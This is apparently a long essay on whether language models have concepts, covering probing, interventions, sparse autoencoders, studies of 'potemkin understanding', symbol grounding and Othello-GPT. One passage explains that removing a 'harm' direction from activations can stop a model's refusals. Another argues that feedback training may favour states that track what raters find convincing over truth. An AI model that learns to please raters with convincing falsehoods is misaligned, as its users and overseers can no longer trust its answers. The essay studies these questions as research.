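2. She runs each request through the language model and records the activations at one layer. This gives her a list of numbers, **h**, for each request.
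3. Using 2,000 of the requests, she fits a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)) comes out near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. The language model's own weights stay as they are.
4. She measures how often the probe is right about the other 1,000 requests.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations carry information about the labels. This is a weak result, because most of the harmful requests may also be hostile in tone, and the probe may have found a state that follows tone, as the snow unit followed snow. The developer needs to test harmful requests that are polite, such as a very polite question about how to put paint thinner in a neighbour's well, and harmless requests that are hostile, such as a demand, full of swearing, for the address of the nearest hazardous waste depot. A probe that sorts these correctly is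 not relying on tone alone. It could still be relying on something else, such as whether the request mentions another person, and each such proxy needs its own test cases.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. For example, the text of a request carries information about whether the request is harmful, and the activations may only preserve that information. Similarly, a good classifier can recognise a wolf from a photograph, but the photograph has no concept of a wolf.

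Finally, the probe may work out harm itself instead of reading it from the model. With 4,096 activations per request, a probe of this kind has so many weights that it could almost certainly fit all 2,000 training labels even if the developer had assigned them at random. Testing on new requests would reveal this, because a fit to random labels doesn't generalise, but it would not reveal that a more powerful probe was working out harm from information the model never combined. One check is to train the same probe on an arbitrary property, for example by randomly assigning every possible opening word to group A or group B and training the probe to predict the group of each request's opening word. If the probe learns this about as well as it learns harm, its success reflects its own flexibility more than anything the model represents.

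### Interventions

An intervention addresses the problem of unused information. The developer changes the activations, leaves the text alone, and sees what happens to the output.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (5, 2) for the request about the neighbour's well, and the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8). The amount of "harm" in the activations is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. To remove it, the developer subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2.24, −1.68) and brings the amount to zero. She puts these numbers back and runs the later layers. If the model now explains how to poison the well, its refusal depended on that direction. If it still refuses, the later layers either did not use the direction or had the same information from somewhere else.

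She can also add the direction to the activations for the harmless request, which should then produce a refusal. Or she can copy all the activations from one request into the model's run on the other. Copying transfers every difference between the two requests, so it works best with pairs that differ in little besides harm.

Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction disrupts a model, so a researcher should compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size. The change should also fit the concept. If the direction represents harm, adding it should make the model more likely to answer yes when asked whether a plan would hurt anybody, without changing its answer about the boiling point of paint thinner. If only the refusals change, the direction may have more to do with refusing than with harm.

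Interventions can't replace tests on unusual cases. If the model refuses whatever sounds hostile, removing its state for hostility stops the refusals, just as removing a state for harm would. Unusual cases help to show what the state responds to, and interventions show whether the output depends on it. Even together, they don't settle whether a state that responds to a harmless insult misrepresents the insult as harmful or correctly represents something broader than harm. To settle that, the developer needs a theory of error, such as those that appeal to selection history.

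### Sharing a role

On the conceptual-role view, also called inferential role semantics, a concept's identity depends partly on the inferences it takes part in. A person with DOG infers from "Rover is a dog" that Rover is an animal. This view can treat Hesperus and Phosphorus as different concepts, because people draw different conclusions from "that is Hesperus" and "that is Phosphorus". It also appeals to people who think language models have concepts, because training on text gives a model rich relations among its internal states even if it never has direct contact with a dog. If inferential role were all that mattered, a model could have DOG simply by making the inferences about dogs that people make.

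Fodor objects that no two people make the same inferences. A vet infers things from "it's a dog" that a child doesn't, so either their concepts differ or some of the vet's inferences don't count. A defender could count only the inferences that are part of the meaning of "dog", not those that reflect beliefs about dogs, but Fodor, following W. V. O. Quine, holds that there is no principled way to separate the two. So if any inferences count, they all do, and people who disagree even slightly have different concepts, a result philosophers call holism.

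Agreeing on nearly everything does not help much. If two people have a 99% chance of agreeing about each of 1,000 inferences involving dogs, and these chances are independent, the probability that they agree about all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Aydede finds Fodor's argument convincing, so he thinks Fodor cannot use the roles of mental symbols to explain how two people share the concept HESPERUS.

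An AI system and a person arguably have the same concept if it plays similar roles in both, even if those roles aren't identical. Researchers can then test whether the system uses the concept roughly as people do, and whether its uses are consistent with one another. For example, a person who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one, write one and correct a faulty one.

### Definitions without use

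Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, acknowledges that it doesn't rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

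Their argument starts from the way exams work. An exam covers only a tiny part of what a student might do with a concept, but it is informative because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant string of text valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

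if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. A language model's interpretation might not belong to *F*ₕ, so the model could answer the same questions correctly and still have the concept wrong.

The experiment used a definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model then had to classify examples, produce new ones under constraints, and edit existing ones. For a literary technique, a typical task was to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". The researchers graded some answers themselves, used programs to grade much of the game theory, and hired psychologists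 to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed particular biases.

The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the edits wrong. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. Guessing gets half the answers right, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often at producing examples (23%) and Qwen2-VL most often (62%).

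Mancoridis and colleagues also asked whether the models had a consistent but unusual version of each concept. They had each model produce an example or a non-example and then, in a separate query, judge what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, then graded their own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time overall, and o3-mini did no better than average on this test.

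*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so the claim that no human would give this combination of answers needs evidence. The post also complains that scaling makes the failure rates look larger than they are. That is fair for the classification figures, but the post also halves the other two columns, which the paper does not describe scaling. The 40% rates appear to be ordinary error rates. The post's author still takes the results as some evidence that the models generalise poorly, and guesses that people would fail less often.

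The production tasks also measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that writes a good paradox but omits the required word "gravity" may still have the concept of a paradox.

### Newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test on five later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They replaced haikus and biases with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They added five further tasks for each of 400 puzzles. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

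GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84–89% of the original puzzles, but all five models succeeded on every added task for only 21–58% of the puzzles, depending on the model. For 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the figure was 1–8%.

Much of this gap seems to be due to unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs. Beger and colleagues also retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Trying the five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single task five times did so in 20.2%. They see this as a reason to test a rule in several ways. But when they left out the task of inventing new pairs, the two figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so repeating a single task would have exposed most of the failures.

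When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another task, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed, because a correct program should reject a wrong answer. But the figure still makes it unlikely that most of the mistakes came from a consistent rule that differed slightly from the intended one.

Near misses were especially hard. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids that people had made, but none of the 64 produced by a deliberately damaged program. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the human grids may fit another rule that also explains the examples. They ran most of the models with little reasoning effort and did not measure human performance on the five added tasks. A person who sometimes adds up a bill wrongly still has the concept of addition, so without a human error rate it is hard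 to know how many of these failures are evidence that the models lack the concepts.

Another experiment, *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), tested models on learning a visual category from one example and a few non-examples. When the researchers supplied the rule, all but one of the models applied it almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98. Ten models scored only 0.46–0.69 when they had to find the rule themselves, even with the images replaced by text. The gap between stating a rule and using it therefore depends heavily on the task.

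### Sharing a similarity structure

The reply to holism was that two people's concepts need only be similar. Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that similarity presupposes identity. Suppose two people's concepts of a dog are similar because both believe that dogs bark. They share this belief only if they have the same concept of barking. If their concepts of barking are also merely similar, then that similarity has to be explained in turn.

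Lalumera replies that concepts can be similar because of parts that are not concepts, such as stored images or the ability to tell certain shapes apart. In a network, these parts could be activations. A layer with 1,000 activations gives every input a position in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and inputs that the network treats alike are usually close together. Two networks might then share a concept if it has the same position relative to other concepts in both.

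A version of the objection applies to networks too. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee study one image classifier that produces 2,048 activations at a late layer and another that produces 1,280. No activation in the first has an obvious partner in the second, so it makes no sense to compare positions directly. Researchers avoid this by comparing distances within each system, a method called representational similarity analysis. They show both systems the same *n* items and measure the distance between every pair in each, which gives two lists of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances. They can correlate these lists whatever the number of activations. The method also works for people, who can rate how different two things are. It still requires both systems to be given the same items, because researchers have to match the robin in one list with the robin in the other. But they can do this by showing both systems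 the same picture, without assuming that the systems share any concepts.

The table gives made-up distances between a robin, a penguin, a bat and a trout, for people and for a model. Ranks are in brackets.

| Pair | People's ratings | Model's distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robin–penguin | 3 (1) | 0.35 (2) |
| Robin–bat | 4 (2) | 0.25 (1) |
| Penguin–bat | 6 (3) | 0.50 (3) |
| Penguin–trout | 7 (4) | 0.60 (4) |
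| Bat–trout | 8 (5) | 0.70 (5) |
| Robin–trout | 9 (6) | 0.80 (6) |

Two ranks differ by 1 and the rest are equal, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation for six pairs is 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35), or about 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the robin's nearest neighbour is now the bat. If the model infers an unfamiliar animal's traits from its nearest neighbour, it will predict that bats have feathers. The correlation weighs every pair equally, but a few pairs near the edge of a category may matter much more than the others.

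Four animals are also too few to rule out chance. Researchers usually test for chance by shuffling the animals' names in one system and recalculating the correlation each time. Four names have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would turn up by chance at least 1 time in 24.

Real networks learn some of the expected structure. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) found that both image classifiers placed cats and dogs closer to each other than to cars. They also tested two language models by dividing the average distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within a group, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences about computer science and sentences from or about Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT, an older model. For hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election, it was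 1.01 in both models.

These models may still be able to tell hate speech from other tweets. Average distances can hide a distinction that a model represents well, because tweets also differ in topic, length and much else. Suppose that activations vary equally and independently in 2,880 dimensions, the number in GPT-OSS-20B, and that the two groups of tweets differ on average by four standard deviations along one of them. The straight-line distance between tweets from different groups would then be only about 0.1% larger than the distance within a group, but a probe using only that dimension would classify about 98% of tweets correctly.

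### Sparse autoencoders

Probes test for a property the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find recurring patterns in the activations without the researcher specifying them first. It is based on the idea that a network may represent more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction across many units.

The autoencoder takes in a list of activations **h** and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths **f**, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild **h** by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In a common version, training reduces

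‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where **ĥ** is the rebuilt list. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second part penalises the use of features, so only a few are active at a time, and λ sets how strict this is. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "animals". Researchers who use the method hope that many features will match properties that people recognise.

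The training objective does not include human categories, though, and can work against them. Suppose that a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that a text about a dog contains both. An autoencoder with one feature for each would use two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dog feature instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could rebuild the same activations alone with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours an animal feature that is active for cats, horses and other animals but not for dogs.

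Someone who labels this feature by its strongest examples will probably call it "animals" and not notice the gap. If it is active for 500 texts and 480 are about animals, the label looks 96% accurate. But if the collection contains 2,000 texts about animals, the feature has missed 76% of them. A comparison with human categories has to count these misses and should include unusual members such as penguins. The number of categories an autoencoder finds also depends partly on the settings the researcher chooses. With more features available, the same saving could lead to separate features for poodles and terriers.

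A sparse autoencoder is therefore best used to find candidate states. Researchers still need to test whether a feature refers to animals, using the same unusual cases and interventions they would use for a probe.

### When the tests disagree

Similarity structure can show that two systems group the same items alike, but it cannot by itself show what either system's states are about. In the animal example, a map of four towns at suitable distances would match people's ratings of the animals perfectly, even though no town refers to a robin.

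| Standard | Test | What success supports | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same reference | Unusual cases and interventions | The state follows the property, and the output depends on it | Proxies that nobody tested, and which responses are errors |
| Same role | Defining, classifying, producing and repairing examples | The system uses the concept much as people do | What the concept refers to, and whether failures are slips or misunderstandings |
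| Same similarity structure | Rank correlation of distances | The system groups the tested items much as people do | What the states are about, and where the boundaries of each category lie |

A good definition of harm from the model is probably the least important of these results for a developer who wants the model to avoid helping with harm, because the internal state that causes its refusals may not match that definition.

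## How trained networks are linked to the world

A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the map of four towns that happened to match people's ratings of animals. The model has states that relate "coconut" to "palm" and "milk", but coconuts affect it only through what people have written about them. People raised similar doubts decades ago about an older kind of AI program.

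### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a program's symbols could mean something without a reader to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. The programs he considered stored facts as symbols and followed rules for rearranging them by their shape. He compared such a program to someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The learner can look up characters but finds only more characters, and so never learns what any of them stand for. Someone who knows what the symbols stand for could understand the program's output, but the meaning would then come from that reader.

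Harnad thinks that only some words need their own link to the world. In *Vector Grounding* (2023), a blog post about language models, he reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. But she has to learn the first 1,000 words another way, which for Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things they name, such as apples, and not just talk about them.

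The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and, without knowing any English, learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when someone asked about an unfamiliar object, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now give plausible answers to questions like that, so the argument is stronger if the castaways never notice the change. In that version, the octopus gives good advice about coconuts even though it has never seen one and does not know that the signals are about anything. Most people still feel that the messages have no meaning of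 their own, and better answers can't change this, because the story already assumes that the answers are as good as they could be.

Language models use lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of the symbols Harnad discussed. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way that written characters are. But this only relates words to other words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how vectors could be about anything in the world without people to interpret them. Harnad doubts that vectors change anything, since doing arithmetic on them is also symbol manipulation.

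### Five senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can solve the problem even when trained only on text. They first distinguish five things researchers mean by "grounding".

| Sense of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
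| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, answers Harnad's question of how symbols get their meaning. The other four kinds of grounding it discusses (sensorimotor, epistemic, communicative and relational) connect one representation to another. A mental picture of a dog is also a representation, so a theory has to explain what makes it a picture of a dog. If it's a picture of a dog because it resembles dogs, then the resemblance provides the link to the world, and storing the picture next to the word adds nothing to that link. A database entry about dogs is only about dogs if its words already are, and two speakers can only agree on a meaning if their thoughts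 already have content. Relations among words might be enough for "and" or "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow, but these words don't stand for things in the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, rejects their solution but agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters for the problem.

### Two conditions

The version that appeared in a journal in February 2026, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a system's internal states to be about something in the world:

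1. they stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to it;
2. a history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

Teleosemantic theories explain how an internal state can misrepresent something by appealing to what the state is supposed to do. They also require the system to use the information the state carries, because otherwise every effect would represent its cause.

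Text seems to meet the causal condition easily. People write about floods because there are floods, so their words carry information about floods, and a network trained on those words can carry it too. Even the order of words can match the order of events, as in Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered." Coelho Mollo and Millière add that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told them about it.

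Harnad accepts that people can learn about things they have never encountered, as blind people learn about colour from sighted people. But a blind person understands the explanation because she has learned many other words through her own experience. A text-only model has learned no words that way. In a blog post about their published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that these models' complete dependence on other people's words makes them substantially different from biological systems, but they don't think it breaks the causal chain.

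The selection condition is harder to meet. Training selects some internal states over others, but it penalizes only errors in predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also acquire ultimate functions, the wider tasks it accomplishes by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Whether a model acquires these functions depends on what each kind of training rewards.

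### What next-word prediction selects for

People can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose local newspapers report 50 kinds of event, each with 2,000 different opening wordings, and the rest of an article depends only on the kind of event. A network could memorise all 100,000 openings and what follows each, or it could identify the kind of event and learn just 50 patterns of continuation. The second approach takes much less memory and also works for wordings the network has never processed. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this pushes training towards states that track events in the world.

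A language model's predictions can be used to compress text. If the model gives the next token a probability of *p*, an ideal code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. The training penalty is the same quantity in different units, so a model that predicts a text better can also store it in less space. Some researchers argue from this that when the text describes an orderly world, the best way to compress it is to represent the causes that produced it.

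However, the causes of a text include its writer's mistakes. Many people have falsely written that goldfish have a three-second memory. A state that tracks what people write about goldfish would predict the next word in such texts better than one that tracks goldfish. Training on prediction therefore favours states that track the world only where the text is accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similarly limited claim, that prediction alone can ground a model's states in some restricted domains, and they are more tentative about this than about their argument from human feedback.

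They also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary task about the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few colour words with the numbers that computers use for those colours, then asked for the numbers for other colour words. The correct answers depend on what the colours are like. But the model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so giving correct answers doesn't cause any state to survive. This probably doesn't count as the kind of selection the theory needs.

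### Othello-GPT

The best evidence for the argument from prediction comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games recorded only as lists of squares. The network had the same basic design as a language model, and they gave it neither the rules nor any information about the board.

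As Coelho Mollo and Millière report, the researchers found that the network's activations nevertheless encoded the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then identified directions in the activations that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. When they intervened on these directions to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

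The opening of a game shows why this is informative. Each player starts with two discs in the middle, and Black plays first, on d3. Black now has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, White has one on e5, and White's only legal moves are c3, c5 and e3. If the disc on d5 were white, d2 and f3 would also be legal, but c5 would not. Suppose a researcher makes this change in the network's activations but leaves the record of the game, "d3", as it is. If the network had only memorised which moves follow "d3", there would be no reason for its predictions to shift towards d2 and f3 and away from c5. If they do shift this way, the network is using its state for d5 to work out which moves are legal.

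A network trained only to predict Othello moves can form internal states that track the board position, and use them. This is weaker evidence about networks trained on ordinary text, because Othello has fixed rules and the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no collection of newspapers determines everything that happened in a town. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this difference, and say that other experiments have found states in language models that carry information about the people and things in a text and affect what the models write.

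### The world or the text

A critic could argue that Othello-GPT's states are about the list of moves, not a board. A computer could generate millions of legal games without any board or disc existing, and a network trained on them would turn out the same. This is the distality problem again, with text in place of the pattern on the retina. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the states' accuracy depends on the actual position in the game. This reply is less convincing when the record always gives the position correctly, because a state that tracks the board would then always match a state that summarises the record.

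If people played on real boards and the scribe sometimes wrote down the wrong square, the written record would differ from the board, but later moves would still depend on the board. A move might look illegal according to the record but be legal if the scribe had made a mistake three moves earlier. A network that detected the mistake would predict the rest of the game better than one that relied on the record. Training on enough games like this would favour states that track the board rather than the record.

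Something similar happens with ordinary text, since a newspaper may report a false rumour on Monday and, on Friday, the consequences of what really happened. An internal state that helps to separate the event from the first report of it then improves prediction. It does not improve prediction when everyone repeats the same mistake and nothing they write later depends on the truth, as with the goldfish. Whether a state is about the world may therefore depend on how the texts that shaped it were produced.

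### What human raters select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from the feedback that developers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In their example, the people who compare answers always choose the more truthful one. An internal state that carries information about the boiling point of water helps produce the chosen answers, so training keeps or strengthens it. Whether the state performs its function depends on water as well as on patterns in text, and it fails if the model gets the boiling point wrong.

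They apply the same reasoning to helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether an answer about paint thinner is harmless depends on what could happen to people if somebody followed it. If raters reject harmful answers because of what could happen, the internal state that causes the model's refusals could acquire the function of tracking harm. The developer would then have a standard by which the model is wrong when it refuses a harmless request, which probes and interventions alone could not provide.

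The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressive performance are separate matters, because many simple animals have internal states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having such states.

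A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers that look true to them. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers, pick the more truthful one in 900, and choose a convincing falsehood in the other 100. A state that tracks truth matches 900 of their choices, while a state that tracks what raters find convincing matches all 1,000. If the network can form both, training will favour the second, and more comparisons by the same raters would only strengthen it.

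Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model's states can have content even when the model is inaccurate. That covers the model's own mistakes, but here the standard it learns from is mistaken. They could add that the raters' choices mostly depend on the truth, so truth helps to explain why the state survived. Millikan and Neander gave a similar answer about dogs and the rabbits' neurons. But a dog look-alike doesn't eat rabbits, whereas raters reward a convincing falsehood just as much as a truth. On a selection theory, then, the state probably represents what raters would approve of. That is still a fact about the world outside the text, so the objection doesn't show that feedback leaves models ungrounded, but it does suggest that a state the developer thinks is about harm might be about people's disapproval.

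Developers can narrow the gap by rewarding results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote works when it is run, but there is no such simple check for harm.

### Same weights, different history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of relying on history. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot exactly. The two models would give the same answers to every question. But the untrained model, like Swampman, lacks the relevant history, so on their view its states would not be about anything until somebody trained it.

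In a variant of the thought experiment, a model trained only on prediction ends up, by chance, with the same weights as a model that was also trained on human feedback. In the prediction-only model, only the states that training on prediction could ground would have content, even though the identical states in the other model represent more.

Such coincidences will never happen in practice, but they show that, if the theory is right, researchers cannot determine content from measurements of a finished model alone. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both models. A developer who accepts the theory has to examine the training data and the raters' instructions as well as the activations.

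### Cameras and sensors

In an early draft of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière tried to weaken the intuition that a camera is enough to link a model's words to the world, and not only to other words. They imagined a brain implant, called a sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement she makes. Millions of people have one from birth. Engineers divide the recordings into clips of, say, five seconds and train a network to predict each clip from the ones before it. The network's states link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch, the sound of the ball and the movements of a kick.

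This network would have about as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. But like a language model, it only predicts the next item in records of people's lives, and it has never acted in the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding does not guarantee referential grounding, and that a model without sensorimotor grounding might still refer to things. They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

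Many people will feel that the sensorigraph network's states are about footballs. If they are right, a system can refer to things just by learning to predict other people's records, which makes it more plausible that the octopus can too. People who disagree can no longer say that a language model lacks only pictures and sounds. Harnad could consistently say that the network also fails, because he requires a system that can itself recognise and handle things in the world.

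CLIP, a model that combines images and text, has one network for images and another for captions, and training teaches them to match the two. With four photographs and their four captions, there are 16 possible pairs. Training raises the similarity scores of the 4 correct pairs and lowers those of the other 12. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this grounds CLIP's states in the world, because the only standard of success is whether a caption matches an image.

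This seems hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction, where training directly checks only whether the next word matches. Photographers took pictures of dogs and other people wrote captions about them, so a state that tracks dogs across breeds and camera angles is an efficient way for CLIP to match pictures with captions. If efficiency can lead Othello-GPT to form states about a board, it is not clear why it can't lead CLIP to form states about dogs. CLIP could instead rely on a proxy for dogs, such as a leash or a lawn, but a text predictor could rely on proxies too.

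Developers have also attached image networks to existing language models without changing the language models' weights, as in Flamingo. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a system keeps whatever referential grounding the language model already had, and that the connection to images adds only some sensorimotor grounding.

### Robots

Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically help link it to the world either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple actions, and separate software moves the robot. If the robot drops a cup, nothing in the language model changes, because nobody trains it on the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that connecting the model to a robot doesn't change what its states are about.

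Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer robot models are different. RT-2 and OpenVLA start from models of language and images, which developers then train to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Their blog post also mentions Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training data include the positions of the robot's own body and records of its actions. A state that carries information about where a cup's handle is can survive this training because it helps the robot pick up the cup. The robot's success depends on the cup itself, which leaves less room for the problem of raters approving false answers.

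The strength of this case depends on how the robot is trained. If a network learns by copying recorded movements, training rewards similarity to the recordings, and the robot's own failures have no effect unless someone adds them to the data. The network is then linked to cups through the people who made the successful recordings, much as a language model is linked to cups through writers. Training on the results of the robot's own attempts would be closer to the way an animal learns. Even then, picking up cups and opening drawers would ground only concepts that affect success at such tasks. It would do little to ground concepts of democracy or of most kinds of harm.

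### Is the link borrowed?

Cojocariu objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that cannot speak, whose ancestors survived because they found food and escaped danger. Training, by contrast, selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, this selection history is connected to the world only through human raters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar worry about writers. They accept that a model's links to the world depend on people, but say this dependence only explains how its states came to have content. Someone who learns about uranium from a teacher also depends on the teacher, but her thoughts about uranium are still her own. The same reply could apply to selection by human judges. Farmers bred sheepdogs by choosing which ones to keep, but few people would say a sheepdog borrows its perception of sheep from the farmer.

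The comparison is limited because sheepdogs can see the sheep. Even if the farmer keeps the wrong dogs, they can still notice sheep he has missed. When a text-only model gets feedback about a property only from raters, it can correct their mistakes only with what it has learned from other texts. Borrowing therefore seems to be a matter of degree. It does the least damage when many independent sources describe the same thing, and the most when a model's training depends on a single group of raters who share a mistake.

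Cojocariu also concludes that no linguistic test can distinguish genuine grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept much of this, because their example of two models with the same weights implies that no conversation would reveal which of them has content.

Harnad says that a language model's words mean something to its users but nothing to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether models understand anything, so they don't contradict him. They compare a model's states to cells in the visual cortex, which can represent an edge without understanding what an edge is. Harnad, who had only skimmed their paper, replied that they were discussing something other than what he had meant by symbol grounding, and much of the dispute does seem to be about which question to ask.

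Another objection concerns speakers' intentions, which determine whether "bank" refers to the side of a river or to a business. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the meanings of expressions generally depend on speakers' intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none of the right kind. But its argument rests partly on the claim that models trained on text have no information about the things words refer to, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. If they are right, a state that tracks riverbanks could cause a model to produce the word "bank", and this would help settle what the word meant without any intention.

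Their conditions may also be too easy to meet. Replying to the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machines to guide successful behaviour, and asks how this is different. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that there is no difference in principle, and that a thermostat's internal state may represent temperature in a very simple way. This fits their separation of content from understanding, but it also makes having content a modest achievement.

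### Contents unlike ours

A network can refer to something in the world without sharing the human concept of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the contents of a model's states may match human concepts only roughly or not at all, and they take this possibility seriously even though people wrote the training data. Training rewards a model for predicting text or pleasing raters, and the features of the world that help with this need not be the ones people have words for.

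People usually describe an Othello disc as black or white, and its colour stays the same until a player traps it. Othello-GPT's internal states instead mark a black disc as "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. There may be no such rule for translating "what raters would object to" into "harm", because the two differ wherever the raters are wrong.

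## Taking over concepts through language

People pick up many of their concepts along with words, sometimes from a single sentence, and don't build most of their concepts from rewards. Someone who has heard of the Higgs boson, for example, can wonder about it without knowing any particle physics. If an AI system can take over concepts in this way, it might share its developers' concept of harm even though its training rewarded something slightly different. This idea is based on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the word for it.

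### How people borrow concepts

In Kripke's account of proper names, somebody first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and other people then pass the name on. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* quotes Kripke's example of a man who has heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The man knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but he can't remember who mentioned him and would have trouble telling Feynman apart from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. When the man uses the name, he still refers to Feynman, because a chain of conversations connects his use of it to Feynman.

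Kripke added the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A person who hears of Napoleon and decides to call her pet aardvark "Napoleon" has started a new chain.

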